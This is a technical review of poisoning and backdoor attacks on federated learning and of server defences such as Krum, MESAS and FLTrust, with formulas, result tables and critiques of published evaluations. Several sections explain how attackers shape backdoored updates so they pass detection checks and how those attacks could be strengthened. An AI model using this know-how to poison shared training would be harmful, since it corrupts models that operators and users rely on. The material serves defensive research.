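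A shift this small can get past a distance check because it is spread over all $d$ parameters. Suppose for simplicity that every parameter varies independently with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates are then about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, while the crafted update is about $\sigma\sqrt{(1+z^2)d}$ from each honest one. For any $z$ below 1, the crafted update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. Krum selects the most central update, which is likely to be the crafted one.

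To plant a backdoor, the attacker searches the range $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$ for parameters that produce it while reducing ordinary accuracy as little as possible. Baruch and colleagues report that controlling 20% of clients was enough to lower a CIFAR10 model's accuracy by 50%, or to plant backdoors in digit and CIFAR10 models without hurting accuracy. Their experiments used IID data, the hardest case for an attacker.

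In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the assumption of a normal distribution with limits taken directly from the distances between honest updates. The attacker starts from the honest average $\bar\Delta$, picks a direction $p$ such as the reverse of that average, and sends $\Delta' = \bar\Delta + \gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies one of two conditions. In the Min-Max attack, no honest update may be further from $\Delta'$ than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

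$$\max_i \|\Delta' - \Delta_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances, which may not exceed that of the most remote honest client:

$$\sum_i \|\Delta' - \Delta_i\|^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

In the simplified case with equal, independent variation, both conditions allow a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter, whatever the share of malicious clients. That is more than *A Little Is Enough* permits when attackers are few. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones did. They also proposed a spectral filter called divide-and-conquer, which they found 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than existing defences.

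Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, ran all three attacks in 2026 on simulated cross-device systems of 1,000 clients or more, sampling 10% per round. They added an attack of their own, which starts from an honest-looking update near the edge of what the server accepts and flips some of its signs. On CIFAR10 the test errors were as follows, where 0.90 is what random guessing would give:

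| Aggregation rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Zhao and colleagues' attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Median | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Bulyan (Krum, then a trimmed mean) | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

When each rule faced the attack that damaged it most, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan had no margin, and the median had a margin of six points. Under Min-Max, Multi-Krum was far worse than no defence. FLAME did best, with errors below 0.18 against all four attacks.

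These figures call for some caution, partly because Zhao and colleagues don't state what share of clients was malicious. The median's error is 0.11 under Min-Max and 0.75 under Min-Sum, which is odd for two attacks with such similar limits and may mean that results vary a lot between runs. The attacks' effect also depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum left the error below 0.07 for all 13 aggregation rules.

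These older attacks fix the direction of the perturbation in advance and search only for its size. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) drops that restriction. Its attacker predicts the next honest model from the history of shared models, then fine-tunes the predicted model until its accuracy is low, while changing it only slightly.

### A penalty for looking unusual

A backdoor has no obvious direction. The attacker has to find it by training, so the constraint has to become part of the training too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the loss that the malicious client minimises:

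$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{unusual}}$$

The first term measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures how unusual the model would be under the server's check. For a server that compares each submitted model with the current shared model, for example, the second term was one minus the cosine similarity between the two. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the model harder to detect but gives the backdoor less weight in training. In a word-prediction task, this method gave higher backdoor accuracy than training without the second term and scaling the result, and it kept the model closer to the shared one.

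One weighted penalty works reasonably well against one check, but Krauß and colleagues show that it has problems against several. Dividing the loss by $\alpha$ leaves the task loss plus a penalty with the fixed weight $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 0.11 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 9 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The update stays outside the honest range if the weight is too small, and the penalty dominates the task loss if it is too large. The attacker can only find a good value by training the model repeatedly, and the best value may change during training.

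The penalties from different checks also differ greatly in size. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) gives an example in which the task loss is 10, one penalty is 1 and another is 0.0001. Training reduces whatever contributes most to the total, so it barely reduces the 0.0001 penalty, even though the server may reject the update for failing that check. Raising the overall weight doesn't help, because it scales both penalties equally.

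A penalty that pulls the update towards one fixed value also constrains the attacker more than necessary. Honest clients produce a range of values, and an update whose value falls anywhere in that range is safe. The penalty keeps distorting the update after it has entered the range, when the attacker would rather optimise for the backdoor.

### AutoAdapt

AutoAdapt (Krauß et al., 2024) gives each check its own weight and adjusts it during training. The malicious clients first train honest models on their clean data and take the same measurements as the server. The lowest and highest values of each measurement define its range. The attacker therefore needs at least two clients and has to measure again in every round. The clients then train on poisoned data without constraints. In the last few passes over the data, the method switches on the constraints to steer the model back into the honest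 ranges.

Each range becomes two inequalities. For a measure $q$ with honest values between $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$, they are $q_{\min} - q \le 0$ and $q - q_{\max} \le 0$. With the left-hand sides written as $h_j$ and the task loss as $f$, the client minimises an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimisation:

$$L = f + \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j \Big(\max(0,\ \lambda_j + \rho h_j)^2 - \lambda_j^2\Big)$$

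Here $\rho$ is a constant and each $\lambda_j$ is a weight that starts at zero. After each step, the method adds $\rho h_j$ to $\lambda_j$ if the model violates constraint $j$, and resets $\lambda_j$ to zero if it doesn't.

For example, suppose the honest range is 0.4 to 0.5, $\rho$ is 10 and the poisoned model measures 0.6. The violation is 0.1, so the constraint's strength is 0 + 10 × 0.1 = 1, and $\lambda$ becomes 1. If the next step brings the measure down to 0.55, the strength is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. It grows even though the violation has halved, and it will keep growing until the measure is back in the honest range. Once the measure falls to 0.49, the weight returns to zero and the model is trained only on the task.

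The reset is the paper's own change to the textbook method, which would reduce the weight only slightly, to 1.4. The constraint would then keep pushing the measure down and could drive it below the range.

Krauß and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. They trained the model on CIFAR10, and the backdoor made it label green cars as birds. They used IID data to make the attacker's job harder, and each client's data filled 40 batches. They had the attacker match two measures that many defences use, the cosine and Euclidean distances between a client's model and the shared model, either for the whole network or layer by layer.

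| What the attacker matched | Constraints | Constrained training needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine, whole model | 2 | 4–7 batches |
| Cosine, each of seven layers | 14 | 1–5 batches |
| Cosine and Euclidean, whole model | 4 | 5–15 batches |
| Cosine and Euclidean, each of seven layers | 28 | 80–160 batches |

In the last case the attacker narrowly missed two of the 28 constraints, with a total remaining penalty of around $10^{-5}$. Krauß and colleagues argue that ordinary detection algorithms wouldn't detect such a small deviation. Across these experiments, the backdoor worked on 80% to 100% of triggered inputs in the malicious clients' models and on 100% in the shared model. With a single fixed weight, the attacker could match the whole model or one layer, but when trying to match every layer, always left at least one outside its range.

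The results held on two other image datasets, two other network designs, other kinds of backdoor and later training rounds. On non-IID data the attacker again met all 28 constraints, but needed up to three passes over the data. Krauß and colleagues had expected non-IID data to make the attack easier, since the honest ranges are wider, but they suggest that the backdoor also pushes the model further out of range at first.

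The paper then tests AutoAdapt against actual defences. Before the attacker adapted, a simple clustering filter separated the malicious models perfectly. Afterwards, it kept every malicious model and dropped one honest model. Krum and Multi-Krum selected only malicious models. The backdoor then worked every time against all three defences. The attack also got past FoolsGold. For FLAME and FLTrust, the paper only discusses how an attacker might proceed.

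The reported 15-fold speed-up compares one AutoAdapt run of 14.6 seconds with nine runs of the older method, one for each candidate $\alpha$, which took 229 seconds in total. A single run of the older method took 25.5 seconds, so an attacker who already knew a good $\alpha$ would get a much smaller speed-up.

A more serious limitation is the malicious share of 45%, the highest possible without a majority. At that level, nine similar models among eleven honest ones easily look like part of the main group, and they supply nearly half of the average. The experiments show convincingly that a backdoored update can satisfy many measurements at once, and this result doesn't depend on the malicious share, because each client trains its own model. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether the backdoor would survive averaging if only 5% of clients sent it.

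### MESAS: more checks than the attacker can satisfy

The defender's natural reply is to pick measurements that are hard to satisfy together. MESAS, short for Metric-Cascades, does this. Krauß and Dmitrienko, who are also two of the people behind AutoAdapt, published it a few months before the attack. The server calculates six quantities for each client's model, both for the whole network and for every layer:

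- the cosine distance from the shared model
- the Euclidean distance from the shared model
- the number of parameters that increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change in any parameter
- the smallest change in any parameter, ignoring those that didn't change

For each quantity, the server splits the clients at the median and tests whether the values above it are spread in the same way as those below. Separate tests compare the means, variances and whole distributions, and another rule flags values more than three standard deviations away. If a test indicates an attack, the server sorts the values into two clusters and removes the clients in the smaller one. It repeats the procedure until no test indicates an attack. An honest round should therefore lose few or no clients, whereas a filter that always splits the clients into two groups removes some even when all are honest.

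Adjusting one quantity can change another. An attacker who scales an update to an inconspicuous length also changes the angle between the client's model and the shared one. Two models can also have the same angle and length but differ in how many parameters increased. Some quantities are hard to control with the kind of training AutoAdapt uses, which relies on how a small change in each parameter would alter the measurement. A small change usually doesn't alter the number of increased parameters at all, so the training has no signal to follow. The largest change depends on a single parameter, and once the attacker has reduced that one, another becomes the largest.

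Krauß and Dmitrienko used nearly the same set-up as for AutoAdapt, with 9 malicious clients among 20 and CIFAR10 images, but the trigger was a pattern of pixels. These are the shares of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked after one attacked round:

| Attack | Plain averaging | MESAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% poisoned data | 42.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% poisoned data | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| 30% poisoned data, last layer matched to honest models | 63.5% | 2.0% |
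| 10% poisoned data, Euclidean distance matched to honest models | 83.7% | 1.9% |
| 30% poisoned data with scaling, each client's data dominated by one class | 63.7% | 1.4% |
| 10% poisoned data, classes and amounts random for each client | 77.4% | 2.4% |

Before the attack, the figure was 1.9% in the first five cases and 5.2% in the last, so MESAS removed nearly all of the backdoor each time. On IID data, ordinary accuracy was 63.4% to 63.6%, the same as when the server averaged only the honest clients. The last row is perhaps the most impressive, because clients' data differed so much that some lacked entire classes. The nine other defences in the comparison let through between 53% and 90%.

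In these tests the margin against backdoors is about 80 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. With one type of backdoor, however, MESAS discarded 81% of the honest clients along with the malicious ones, because an honest outlier had disrupted the majority. MESAS took 24 seconds per round for 20 clients, compared with 0.12 seconds for averaging. An operator also has to choose how strong the statistical evidence must be before the server acts, and the right setting depended on how the data were distributed.

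Krauß and Dmitrienko separately tested an attacker who tries to match all six quantities, which the attacks in the table weren't designed to do. This attacker scales all the penalties to the same size before adding them up. The attacker matched the cosine distance, the Euclidean distance and the largest and smallest changes, but the variance and the number of increased parameters still revealed the attack. In a few experiments the attacker also matched the variance, but ordinary accuracy fell severely. The attacker never matched the number of increased parameters.

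This is encouraging, but it shows only that one search method failed. The attacker still used a fixed set of weights, the approach that AutoAdapt was built to improve on, and Krauß and colleagues did not test AutoAdapt against MESAS. The number of increased parameters also gives the training method no useful gradient, which makes a suitable update harder to find but doesn't prove that none exists. Machine-learning researchers often replace such functions with a smooth approximation.

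The evaluation of MESAS also didn't include an attacker who sees every update. The malicious clients knew how MESAS worked but had to estimate the honest values by training honest models themselves. If they had seen every update in the round, they could have run the server's statistical tests before sending anything and revised their own updates until no test gave a signal. Few real attackers would have that access. But the tests compare each client with the round's median, which these attackers could only guess from nine clients' data, so some of MESAS's success may come from the attackers' limited knowledge.

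## Attacks on trust scores based on a server's reference update

If a server only compares clients' updates with one another, enough malicious clients can shift what counts as normal. FLTrust avoids this by comparing each client's update with a reference update that the server computes from the root dataset. In any given round, the number of malicious clients does not affect the reference update, so an attacker has to do damage with updates that partly agree with it.

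### The rule in full

With the trust score $TS_k = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0))$, the server computes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\,\sum_k TS_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

and adds $\eta\Delta$ to the model. Every update ends up exactly as long as the reference, so the server shrinks long updates and stretches short ones. The reference itself isn't part of the average, and neither are the clients' dataset sizes, so a client gains nothing by lying about its size.

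Suppose the reference is (0.2, 0.2), honest clients B and C send (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2), and the attacker sends (−4, −4). B scores 0.89, C scores 0.98 and the attacker scores 0, so the aggregate is about (0.17, 0.21). If the attacker sends (1, 0) instead, it scores 0.71 and the server shrinks its update to (0.28, 0). The aggregate becomes (0.20, 0.15), so the attacker has changed its direction with an update that doesn't oppose the reference.

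Cao and colleagues changed the parts of the rule one at a time and measured the test error on non-IID handwritten digits, with 20 malicious clients out of 100:

| Version | No attack | Attack designed for the trimmed mean | Scaled-up backdoor | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
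| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reference update also averaged in | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Keeping the negative scores does harm even without an attack, presumably because they can bring the sum in the denominator close to zero. A server that ignored the clients and trained only on its 100 root examples had an error of 0.21, so the clients' updates are useful even when a fifth of the clients are malicious. The 0.94 in the last row is odd and matters for judging the adaptive attack.

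### A theorem that guarantees very little

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model $w^*$, for any number of malicious clients. They assume that the expected loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. They also assume that gradients on single examples do not deviate too far from their mean, that the root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from one distribution, and that each client takes a single gradient step per round.

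None of the paper's six experiments meets all these conditions. Five use neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, and the sixth uses data from 30 people, whose movements differ.

Under the assumptions, the following holds with high probability after $t$ rounds:

$$\|w_t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\,\eta\,\varepsilon_1}{\rho}$$

$$1 - \rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\,\eta\,\varepsilon_2 + 2\,\eta L$$

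Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ measure the error in the reference update. Both decrease as the root dataset grows and increase with the number of parameters. With 100 root examples and 100,000 parameters, $\varepsilon_1$ is about 60 times the typical spread of a single example's gradient.

The bound is useful only if $1-\rho$ is below 1, so that the first term shrinks towards zero, but $1-\rho$ is never below 1. The proof sets $\eta = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term of $1-\rho$ equal to $\mu/L$. If $\mu/L$ is 0.1, then $1-\rho$ is at least 0.999 + 0.1 = 1.099, and the bound grows by about 10% per round. The algebra shows that other values of $\eta$ don't bring $1-\rho$ below 1 either.

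The proof's first step already allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by up to twice the gradient's length, even if the reference is perfect. An aggregate with the same length as the gradient but the opposite direction would satisfy this bound.

A tighter proof might give a real guarantee for a small malicious share, but not for "an arbitrary number" of malicious clients. Suppose the loss is shaped like a round bowl, every client is malicious, and all of them send the same update, almost at right angles to the reference. Their scores are tiny but positive, and the rule divides by the sum of the scores, so the combined update is the malicious one at full length. The model then moves sideways around the bowl and ends each round slightly further from the bottom.

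### How far an attacker can push sideways

A calculation shows how much room the rule leaves when most clients are honest. Take 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and measure everything in units of the reference's length. Each honest update has a cosine of 0.4 with the reference, and the honest sideways parts cancel. The figure of 0.4 is realistic for at least one system, since Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, measured average honest scores of 0.38 to 0.43. The malicious clients all send an update with cosine $c$ whose sideways part points in one direction of their choice. The aggregate then moves in that direction by

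$$\frac{20\,c\,\sqrt{1-c^2}}{20\,c + 80 \times 0.4}$$

A low $c$ gives the update a large sideways part but little weight, and a high $c$ does the reverse:

| Malicious cosine | Malicious share of the weight | Sideways movement | Forward movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 29% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 36% | 0.16 | 0.58 |

The push is greatest at a cosine of about 0.65, where the malicious clients get higher trust scores than the honest ones, so they receive 29% of the weight despite making up only 20% of the clients. The model even moves forward faster than its rate of 0.40 without an attack.

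If the server rescaled the updates and took a plain average, the largest sideways push would be 0.20, so trust weighting doesn't reduce the push in this case. It does prevent backward attacks. With rescaling alone, malicious clients could cut the forward movement from 0.40 to 0.12 by sending the reverse of the reference, but with trust scores they can't get it below 0.38.

How far an attacker can push the aggregate depends heavily on how well the honest clients' updates agree with the reference. The largest push is 0.12 when their cosine similarity to the reference is 0.9, and 0.48 when it is 0.1. The largest push also grows with the share of malicious clients. At a cosine of 0.4, it is 0.06 when 5% of clients are malicious and 0.44 when 45% are.

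The attacker doesn't need to see the reference update. They can train 20 clean updates on the malicious clients' own data, and under the same assumptions, the average of these has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the reference. That is close enough for a push of about 0.20.

As with a plain cosine check, the effect of malicious updates accumulates if the attacker keeps the same direction from round to round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that earlier attacks lack this consistency, so once a defence has weakened them, their remaining effects cancel out across rounds. An attacker can also get around FLTrust by concentrating the malicious changes in a small part of the network.

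The server can partly counter this attack simply by capping every trust score at the round's median. Clients would then gain nothing by scoring 0.65, and the largest push would fall from 0.22 to 0.18. It might also be worth checking any group of clients that consistently outscores the others, although clients with unusually representative data would also score consistently higher.

### The original adaptive attack

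Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attacker who knew the aggregation rule, the server's reference update and every honest update. The attacker used the objective of Fang and colleagues, which rewards movement against the signs of the honest aggregate, with FLTrust's formula as the aggregation rule.

The attack starts from the one designed for the trimmed mean, then improves one malicious update at a time while holding the others fixed. Cao and colleagues considered the exact gradient impractical to compute, so they used a zeroth-order method, which estimates the gradient from values of the objective alone. The attacker nudges the update in a random direction, measures how much the objective changes, moves the update along that direction in proportion to the change, and rescales it to length 1. The attacker takes ten such steps for each malicious update in each of ten passes.

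These are the test errors with 20% of clients malicious and all clients taking part in every round:

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, worst untargeted attack tested | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, IID | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Handwritten digits, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
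| CIFAR10 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phone sensor data | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

On CIFAR10, FLTrust's error was 70 points lower than that of averaging under attack, and only 2 points higher without an attack. This is an excellent margin if the adaptive attack was close to the strongest possible.

FLTrust's error under the adaptive attack equals its error under the trimmed-mean attack to two decimal places on all six datasets. The optimisation started from the trimmed-mean attack and apparently did not improve on it.

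This is expected because the search is so short. It uses 100 random directions per round for each malicious update, and in a space of 100,000 dimensions, these capture only about 3% of the gradient's length.

The search through 100,000 dimensions was also unnecessary. A malicious update affects the objective only through its cosine with the reference and its dot product with the vector of signs, so the best update must lie in the plane of those two vectors. Anyone re-evaluating FLTrust should start by searching over one angle for each malicious client instead.

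Other results in the paper also suggest that the search missed strong attacks. In one experiment on IID digits, 60% of the root examples came from a single class. The adaptive attack raised the error to 0.12, while an attack designed for Krum raised it to 0.89. An attack tailored to FLTrust should not do so much worse than one tailored to another defence.

The version of FLTrust that averages in the reference update had an error of 0.94 under the adaptive attack, compared with 0.06 for the standard version. Cao and colleagues explain that a small root dataset makes the reference inaccurate, and that giving it a trust score of 1 reduces the honest clients' influence. This may account for the version's slightly higher error without an attack. But the reference update is clean, and training on it alone gives an error of 0.21, so it's hard to see how adding it to the average could raise the error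 to 0.94. More likely, the attack's search happened to find a damaging update against this version and missed one against the standard version.

However, the adaptive attack sometimes did far better than its starting point when the root dataset was biased. On tissue images with 60% of the root data from one class, for example, it raised the error to 0.89, while the trimmed-mean attack it started from reached only 0.20. The search could therefore find improvements at least some of the time, so its failure with a representative root dataset is some evidence that the defence is robust in that setting.

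Cao and colleagues also varied the malicious share on non-IID digits and report that FLTrust tolerated up to 90% under the attacks they tried, although elsewhere they say it tolerates "over 40%" under the adaptive attack on the same data. With 90 malicious clients out of 100 and honest cosines of 0.4, the largest possible sideways push is 0.83. If a model survives training under these conditions, the attacker probably did not exploit the full push available. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

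The FLTrust paper does not test an adaptive backdoor attack. Its backdoor attack trains on triggered examples and multiplies the update by the number of clients. FLTrust's rescaling cancels that multiplication, and the attack success rate was at most 0.03 on every dataset. An attacker who knew about the rescaling would skip the multiplication and look for a backdoor among updates that score well, since these can still have a large component perpendicular to the server's reference update.

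### Faker

Wang, Hu and Zou (2023), in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, report an attack called Faker that defeats FLTrust and several other defences. Each malicious client trains an honest local model $w$ and multiplies every parameter $w_j$ by a positive number $a_j$. The attacker wants the result to be similar to the honest model and the multipliers to be large, so it maximises the product of a similarity measure and the sum of the multipliers. For FLTrust this is

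$$f(a) = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j^2\,\cdot\,\sum_j a_j}{\sum_j a_j^2 w_j^2}$$

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used one multiplier for one layer and another for the rest of the network, and optimised only the first. The attack takes a few hundredths of a second and needs no knowledge of other clients.

However, the formula doesn't describe FLTrust, because it compares whole models, while FLTrust compares updates. The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose the shared model is (10, 4) and honest training changes it to (9.9, 4.2). The attacker multiplies the trained model's first parameter by 1.1 and sends (10.89, 4.2). The two local models have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their updates, (−0.1, 0.2) and (0.89, 0.2), have a cosine similarity of −0.24. If the reference update pointed the same way as the honest update, FLTrust would give the attacker no weight.

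Wang and colleagues define similarity as the cosine times the poisoned model's length divided by the honest model's length, but their formula mistakenly inverts this ratio. Neither version fits a server that rescales every update.

The results for FLTrust on IID data, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, were these test errors:

| Dataset | No attack | Attack based on Fang and colleagues | Attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Faker |
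| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On CIFAR10, the two older attacks did almost as much damage as Faker, so little of the damage can be due to Faker's method. The older attacks' success is surprising because no attack raised FLTrust's CIFAR10 error above 0.20 in Cao and colleagues' experiments, which used the same share of malicious clients and less favourable data.

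A likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues' server compared whole models rather than updates. Local models that start from the same shared model nearly always have a positive cosine similarity, so such a server would accept almost anything. That fits their finding that FLTrust accepted every malicious submission from all three attacks over 100 rounds on each of the three datasets. They also write that the defences evaluated "local models" converted to vectors. No public code seems to be available, so this remains an inference. Until someone repeats the experiment on updates, however, Faker is weak evidence against FLTrust.

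Some of the figures also conflict. On non-IID digits, one table gives FLTrust's error under Faker as 0.90 with 20% malicious clients and 0.11 with 50%, but another gives 0.90 with 50%. For Fashion-MNIST with 50% malicious clients, the two tables give 0.03 and 0.72.

Faker also raised the error under five other defences, again on IID data with 20% of clients malicious:

| Defence | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
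| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| Norm bound | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| FLAME | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.77 | 0.46 → 0.48 |
| DiverseFL (cosine and length against clean data) | 0.06 → 0.56 | 0.18 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.65 |
| ShieldFL (repeated cosine comparisons) | 0.07 → 0.90 | 0.15 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.68 |

The norm-bound results have the same weakness. The attack keeps the norm of the whole model no greater than the honest model's. In the example, (4.2, 9.9) and (9.9, 4.2) have the same norm, but the first amounts to an update of norm 8.3, while the honest update's norm is 0.22. A bound on update norms would shrink or reject the attacker's update.

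Krum gives the same result whether it compares models or updates, because two models are exactly as far apart as their updates. Faker raised Krum's error on IID digits only to 0.18, while the attack designed for Krum raised it to 0.90 in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

Wang and colleagues propose a countermeasure in which the server computes similarity on a random half of the parameters, chosen after the clients have submitted. They report that it lowered FLTrust's CIFAR10 error under Faker from 0.85 to 0.55, which is FLTrust's error on the same non-IID data without an attack. It is unclear why this would work. Unless a few parameters dominate, the cosine over a random 50,000 of 100,000 parameters will be within about 0.01 of the cosine over all of them, so an update that passes one check should pass the other. The reported errors also match, in all 54 comparisons, those of an older defence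 that tests each model on clean data. FLTrust already compares updates instead of models, which is a simpler defence against Faker.

### What a poor root dataset costs

FLTrust's margin depends on the quality of the root dataset much more than on its size. On non-IID digits, Cao and colleagues tried between 50 and 500 root examples. A hundred were enough, and more reduced the errors only slightly. They then kept the size at 100 and drew a growing share of the examples from one class. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 is unbiased. The table gives the error without an attack, followed by the error under the worst untargeted attack they tried:

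| Share of root data from one class | Digits, non-IID | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

A moderate bias in the root dataset did little harm, but a large enough bias removed the protection. On Fashion-MNIST, a root dataset with 60% of its examples from one class raised the error by only 4 points when nobody attacked, but it left the model completely open to attack. An operator might therefore miss the problem, since good accuracy without an attack doesn't show that the root dataset is good enough.

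Mouri and colleagues found the same pattern on a dataset of purchases with 20% of clients malicious. More bias lowered the accuracy without an attack and increased the damage from their own attack. They then ran all their other FLTrust experiments with a share of 0.1, where FLTrust withstood every attack they tried, including their own. Their good results for FLTrust therefore assume that the operator collected the root data well.

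Bias in the server's data weakens the defence because it tilts the reference update towards the over-represented class. Honest clients with other data then get lower trust scores, which gives the attacker more influence over the aggregate. In the sideways calculation, reducing the cosine similarity between honest updates and the reference from 0.4 to 0.1 more than doubles the largest push the attacker can make.

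A small but unbiased root dataset is less dangerous, at least if it stays secret. Its reference is noisy, which lowers honest clients' scores, but an attacker who can't see the noise loses the same proportion of their own score. Secrecy therefore matters most when the root dataset is small. Suppose honest updates have a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and the reference has a cosine of only 0.5 with it, so honest clients score 0.4. If 20% of clients are malicious, an attacker with a copy of the root dataset can push the model sideways by 0.22 per round, while one who knows only the true direction can push it by about 0.13.

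The server must also keep the root dataset clean. Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons this dataset or if the operator collects it from the internet. Having employees create the examples, as Google did for Gboard, protects against poisoning but may bias the dataset, because employees may not type, speak or take photographs the way users do.

### Tests and successors since 2025

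Zhang and colleagues tested FLTrust on handwritten digits with 5, 10 and 24 malicious clients out of 50. Against model poisoning, it was one of the two best defences tested, and its accuracy fell by only about 1% as the malicious share rose to 48%. It did much worse against data poisoning, where FLAME was the most effective.

A trust score gives zero to an obvious attack such as a sign-flipped update. It is weaker against a client that trains on mostly clean data with some poisoned examples, because that client's update still points mostly in the same direction as the server's reference update.

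Perifanis and Pavlidis measured the effect in October 2026, in a system that resembles how companies now often build models. They took an image classifier that others had already trained on a large public dataset and adapted it centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch. They then let ten clients with non-IID data train only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. The server kept 1,000 images from the central stage as its root dataset. Each malicious client stamped a small pattern on 20% of its training images and labelled them as donuts. After 50 rounds, the results were:

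| Malicious clients out of 10 | Average honest score | Average malicious score | Malicious weight: averaging / FLTrust | Attack success rate: averaging / FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 10% / 5% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 34% / 18% | 21.9% / 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 50% / 27% | 31.3% / 4.0% |
| 10 | none | 0.25 | 100% / 100% | 54.7% / 50.2% |

FLTrust did not measurably reduce accuracy and added about 6% to the running time. It never gave a client a score of zero, so its protection came entirely from lowering weights and scaling updates to the same length. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising over the last ten rounds, from 3.0% to 4.0%.

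The study also tested clients that labelled circles as donuts. Across both attacks, the malicious clients' trust scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.29. Clients with few circles to relabel scored highest, since most of their training was honest.

As Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge, these attackers weren't adaptive and neither scaled their updates nor shaped them to suit the rule. The three malicious clients each scored 0.22 and together got 18% of the weight, so they could push the model sideways by at most 0.18. By the same calculation, three attackers who aimed for a cosine of about 0.6 would get 38% of the weight and could push it by 0.30. The root images also came from the same source as the test images, which favours the defence, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. The margins of 20 and 27 points against backdoors are therefore probably the best the defence could achieve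 in this setting.

Several newer schemes change where the reference comes from or how the server uses it. *FoggyTrust* (2026) computes trust scores within groups of ten clients instead of across all 100. This helped against model poisoning but not against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. The paper argues that grouping fails there because wrongly labelled data still produce plausible, mutually consistent updates, and because a group of ten leaves less room for error when scores are noisy.

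Other schemes don't use a root dataset. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) scores clients against their peers, builds up trust over time and combines the scores with a trimmed mean. Its attackers relabel every example as the next class and otherwise train normally, and the study doesn't test backdoors or fake clients. Peer scores also lack FLTrust's main advantage, a standard that malicious clients can't outvote.

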